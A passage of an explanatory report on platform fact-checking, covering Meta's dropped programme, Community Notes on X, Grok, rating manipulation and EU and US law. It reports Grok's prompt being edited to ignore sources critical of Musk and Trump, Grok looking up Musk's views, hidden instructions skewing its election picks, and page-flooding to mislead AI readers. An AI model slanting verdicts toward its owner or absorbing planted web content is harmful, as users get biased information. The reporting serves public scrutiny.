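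Training aims for a longer-lasting improvement by teaching people to recognise common tricks. Linegar and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis that found this kind of inoculation helps people distinguish reliable from unreliable information. Sander van der Linden, who worked on both election studies, also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Talking people out of one false belief doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* found that AI conversations corrected particular beliefs but didn't make people better at judging new claims. A platform could use training alongside warnings, which would still be needed for claims that depend on specialist knowledge.

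Letting readers opt in, showing them sources and stating uncertainty can make downranking more acceptable, but only if the platform discloses it. Readers who don't know about the downranking can't agree to it or check the evidence for the verdict behind it. The simplest disclosure would be a label on every downranked post, with the platform's reasons and a setting that restores the post's normal position.

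## Who controls the verdict, and who can contest it?

A warning system has three powers: choosing which claims to check, setting the standard of evidence, and deciding what a verdict does to a post. Meta's old programme split these powers between the company and outside fact-checkers. On X, volunteers decide which notes are good enough, but the company now writes most of the notes they approve. Grok's owner sets the standard for its answers and has changed it more than once. EU law lets people contest a decision that makes their posts harder to find, while US law mostly leaves labels to the platforms.

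### Three powers in three systems

| Power | Meta's third-party fact-checking | Community Notes on X | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing claims | Fact-checkers, partly from posts Meta suggested | Users, and AI writers working from X's feeds | Whoever asks |
| Setting the standard of evidence | Each fact-checking organisation, under a shared code | Volunteer raters, through X's scoring rule | The company that owns Grok |
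| Deciding what happens to the post | Meta | X | Nothing happens to the post |

Under the old arrangement, Meta suggested posts, but fact-checkers chose claims by their own editorial standards, according to PolitiFact, one of Meta's American partners.

Each power can distort the result even when the others are used perfectly. Suppose supporters of two parties each publish 100 false posts, and a checker examines 60 from one side and 20 from the other and makes no mistakes. All 80 warnings are correct, so no author could win an appeal. But readers may conclude that one side spreads three times as many falsehoods.

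### Why Meta ended fact-checking in the United States

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would replace its American fact-checkers with a version of Community Notes. In a video quoted by Hammer (2025) in *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*, he said there had been "too many mistakes and too much censorship". He also said that fact-checkers were too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created.

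More than 100 fact-checking organisations signed the International Fact-Checking Network's reply, *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world's fact-checkers* (2025). They pointed out that they had never had the power to remove posts. Meta's staff decided how to label posts and how far to reduce their reach, and Meta had ignored suggestions for less intrusive labels. Meta had also exempted politicians, against the fact-checkers' wishes. Many of the signatories had a stake in the outcome because they relied on Meta's money.

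The fact-checkers have the stronger argument about censorship. They knew that a "false" rating would reduce a post's reach, so they share some responsibility. But Meta could have kept their ratings without demoting posts. It has since done something similar with community notes, which don't reduce a post's reach, according to Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*.

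The complaint about mistakes is harder to assess, because Meta ran several systems that made them. In its announcement, Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its removals might be wrong, but those were posts it took down for breaking its rules, and fact-checkers did not remove posts. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* likewise attributes Zuckerberg's frustration to errors in Meta's automated moderation, and to fear of retribution from Donald Trump. When reporters asked Trump whether his threats had prompted the change, he answered "probably".

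The new system is far smaller. Mündges, who coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, compares the 50,000 notes that Meta published in about a year and a half with the 49.3 million items that carried fact-check labels in the EU in 2025. The figures are not directly comparable, because the EU is a bigger market and matching software probably put most of those labels on copies of checked posts, whereas each copy needs its own note. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. It has not said what result would persuade it to keep professional fact-checkers there.

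### Do checkers favour one side?

Counting warnings can't show whether fact-checkers unfairly target conservatives. In the earlier example, a biased choice of posts produced 60 warnings for one side and 20 for the other. An unbiased checker who caught a third of each side's false posts would produce the same totals if one side had published 180 false posts and the other 60.

A Community Note needs support from people who usually disagree, but notes still appear more often on posts by Republicans, according to a 2025 study cited by Mohammadi and colleagues. *Turns out Community Notes are also "biased"* (Mantzarlis, 2025) points out that Meta dropped fact-checkers it called biased and copied a system with a similar imbalance.

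This makes it hard to blame the whole imbalance on left-leaning journalists, but the choice of which posts to flag could still be uneven. The bridging algorithm only evaluates notes that someone has written, and contributors are more likely to call a post misleading when it comes from the other side. In the programme's early days, most notes were on posts by people who seemed to lean liberal. That changed as more contributors joined, so the balance depends partly on who takes part. Mohammadi and colleagues also describe research in which strongly political contributors flagged twice as many posts as others with no noticeable loss of quality, so even accurate flags can fall more heavily on one side.

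*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Rand and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence about who shares misinformation. It studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended far more of the pro-Trump users than of the pro-Biden ones, but the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans judged the sites' quality. This shows that a neutral policy can punish one side more. However, rating whole sites is a crude substitute for checking each claim, and the result covers only one country and one period.

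So a difference in behaviour probably explains much of the imbalance in the United States. To find out how much selective checking adds to it, researchers would need to draw a random sample of popular posts, have a politically mixed panel judge them, and see which of the false ones the fact-checkers had picked.

### What an owner can change

A chatbot's operator can change its standard of evidence by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, then the company behind Grok, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the line after people complained. Until then, Grok could have left out the most relevant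 evidence when a user asked whether Musk had spread a false claim.

*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok in July to assume that media viewpoints were biased. The New York Times then put 41 political questions to Grok under the different prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025). A few sentences of instruction could evidently shift many answers, though not always in the direction Musk seemed to want.

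The test used questions of opinion, so it doesn't show how much Grok's factual verdicts changed. In the fact-check requests from February to September 2025, Grok still rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'.

An owner can also influence a chatbot without giving it an order. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a question, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). In xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt and published the new version.

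Published prompts may be incomplete. An October 2026 study by Convovo, with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, tested AI models on nearly 500 US election races. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers found extra, invisible instructions in some Grok queries. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of the races, while OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). Recommending a candidate differs from checking a claim. But Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access, which suggests that much of its preference came from its search queries and the pages it retrieved.

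Volunteers still approve each Community Note, which should make the system harder for an owner to control, but X has gained a great deal of power over which claims get a note. Six accounts that X runs wrote 55% of the notes displayed in September 2026, and more than 90% of the notes that AI programs proposed, according to *Briefing* (DiResta and Mantzarlis, 2026). Outsiders had known for months that a few AI accounts dominated the programme, but not that X owned them.

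Miller and colleagues, who built X's program, say that it gets no special access. DiResta argues that X still has advantages. X's accounts drafted about 240,000 notes in June to get about 3,600 displayed, and few unpaid outsiders could afford that volume. Notes often cite other posts on X, which the company can search for free while outsiders pay. X's rules also forbid outsiders from using X content to train or fine-tune a frontier model, as the company did for its own note writer.

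There is no evidence that X has used this position to protect anyone. But if it set its program to skip posts by Musk, raters would have no bad note to reject, and the omission would be easy to miss. People and outside programs could still write the missing notes, so the danger grows if fewer of them do.

### What outsiders can change

A small group can also hide a note by rating it unhelpful. During the 2024 UK general election, according to Indicator, five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others linked to the Conservative Party. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts unhelpful and often argued that no note was needed. An unusually high share of the notes then disappeared. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and some of their objections were correct.

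The earlier example of the bridging algorithm shows why this can work. Note B had support from 35 of 50 raters on each side, which gave it a score of 0.45, above the 0.4 threshold. If ten more accounts on the right all reject it, support on the right falls from 70% to 58%, the average across the two sides falls to 64%, and the score drops to 0.39. X would then hide the note, although the ten accounts are only 9% of its raters. This is in line with simulations Indicator cites, in which 5–20% of raters could suppress notes they targeted.

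*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) analysed the public record from 2021 to 2025 and found that a small minority of users supplied a disproportionate share of ratings. These users may be conscientious, but when so few people supply so many of the ratings, anyone who wants to influence the system has fewer people to outvote.

Other claims of manipulation are weaker. The Federalist (2024), a conservative outlet, cited a user of the Kamala Harris presidential campaign's chat server to allege that the campaign wanted volunteers to block notes it disliked. Even if it did, that doesn't prove that any note disappeared. Alice, a company that sells detection tools, looked at 156 posts that had notes and promoted a Russian propaganda network. About 12% of the notes, or roughly 19, supported the propaganda.

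Musk said in February 2025 that notes were "being gamed" (Indicator, 2025). Some remedies for gaming would give X more control over notes, since X writes the scoring rule and decides which ratings look suspicious.

Sincere partisan disagreement can keep a note hidden without any organised campaign, and from the outside the two can look much the same. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed 1.9 million notes, using data on political leanings in 13 countries, and concluded that the design itself leaves divisive material under-moderated. The unpublished notes about the Los Angeles vote count are one example.

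An influence operation can also mislead AI systems that read the web by publishing large numbers of pages for them to find. This works best on subjects that reliable outlets have barely covered. It could affect both chatbots and AI note writers, although human raters would still have to approve a note.

### What the law requires

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, including risks to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable steps against them. Labeling false claims is one possible step, but the Act doesn't require it or make false claims illegal.

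The Act also protects authors. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post's visibility, including by demoting it, must tell the author why and disclose any use of automation in the decision. Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't let software alone decide the complaint. Article 21 lets the author take the dispute to an independent body, but that body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

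These rules probably cover a "false" rating that reduces a post's reach, but may not cover a note that doesn't affect reach. A platform must give reasons when it treats a post as illegal or as a breach of its terms, and adding a note does neither. The Act's list of restrictions doesn't include labels, although the European Commission's public database of platforms' decisions has a category for them.

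The EU's voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation covers fact-checking in more detail. Signatories can commit to working with fact-checkers across the EU and using their verdicts consistently. Since July 2025, the code has been a benchmark for judging whether a large platform is dealing with its risks. But companies choose which commitments to accept, and Twitter left an earlier version of the code in 2023.

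In the United States, the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so someone whose post Facebook labels can't use it to challenge the label, and it protects Facebook's right to apply one. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what its feed shows as the platform's own expression, and mentioned warnings attached to posts as an example of how platforms moderate. A law that banned such warnings or forced a platform to call disputed political claims false would probably be unconstitutional.

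Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in that case whether a person with free-speech rights has made an expressive choice when a company hands its decisions to an AI tool. The Court has not settled this question, which bears directly on automatic warnings. People whose posts are labeled may also be able to sue for defamation, because Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts, doesn't cover a platform's own words. They would have to show, among other things, that the label stated something false about them as fact.

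Officials can ask a platform to add labels but can't threaten it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government may not coerce private companies into suppressing views it dislikes. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court considered complaints that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. It found that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it didn't decide whether the pressure amounted to coercion. The rule against coercion should also apply when an official threatens a company for labelling posts, since the label is the company's own speech.

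### Appeals, audits and rival checkers

Appeals correct individual mistakes, but often too late for a post to regain the readers it lost, as with the posts about the Kyiv monastery. While a platform considers a serious appeal, it could restore the post's normal reach but keep the label until it reaches a decision.

Appeals also correct only the mistakes that someone challenges. The classifier in the earlier illustration gave 180 correct warnings and 980 wrong ones. If a tenth of the wrongly labelled authors appealed and all of them won, 882 wrong warnings would remain, and precision would rise only from 16% to 17%.

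Publishing separate error rates for each party's posts would help reveal bias. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act already requires platforms to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but an average could hide a much higher error rate for one party. Suppose 10% of the warnings on one side's posts are wrong and 15% on the other's. An auditor would need to recheck about 680 randomly chosen warnings from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which a large platform could afford. The auditor should also sample posts without warnings, since a system can favour a party by not flagging its false claims.

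X deserves credit for publishing its notes, ratings and scoring code. Outsiders needed them to find the British accounts and to measure X's own share of notes. But contributors use pseudonyms, and outsiders learned only from Indicator's reporting that the most active one was tied to a cybersecurity company that automatically wrote notes about cryptocurrency scams. Auditors also can't tell from the code how a language model will judge a particular post, so they need to test the model itself. X has been less open in other ways. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

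Meta publishes much less data than X. According to its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, Meta promised data comparable to X's. Mantzarlis reported that by November 2026 Meta offered only a page linking to about 40 recent notes. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 displayed notes from a data feed behind that page, but the feed omits notes that raters rejected, so nobody outside Meta can study whether partisans are suppressing accurate ones.

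Competition between checkers would reduce an owner's power more directly. The social network Bluesky lets users subscribe to labelling services that other people run, so a reader who distrusts one can switch to another. But people may choose the checker that suits their politics. When researchers offered people a choice of two chatbots, most conservatives picked the right-leaning one, which was worse at recognising true headlines. A platform could list each service's audited error rate beside its name, though some readers would still choose by politics.

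Rival checkers can also compete for approval from the same raters, as AI writers do on Community Notes, so that readers don't get a separate set of verdicts for each side. This limits X's influence only if outsiders have a realistic chance of matching X's own program. X could give approved writers free access to search its posts and cap the share of daily submissions that come from its own accounts, though the cap might mean fewer notes at first.
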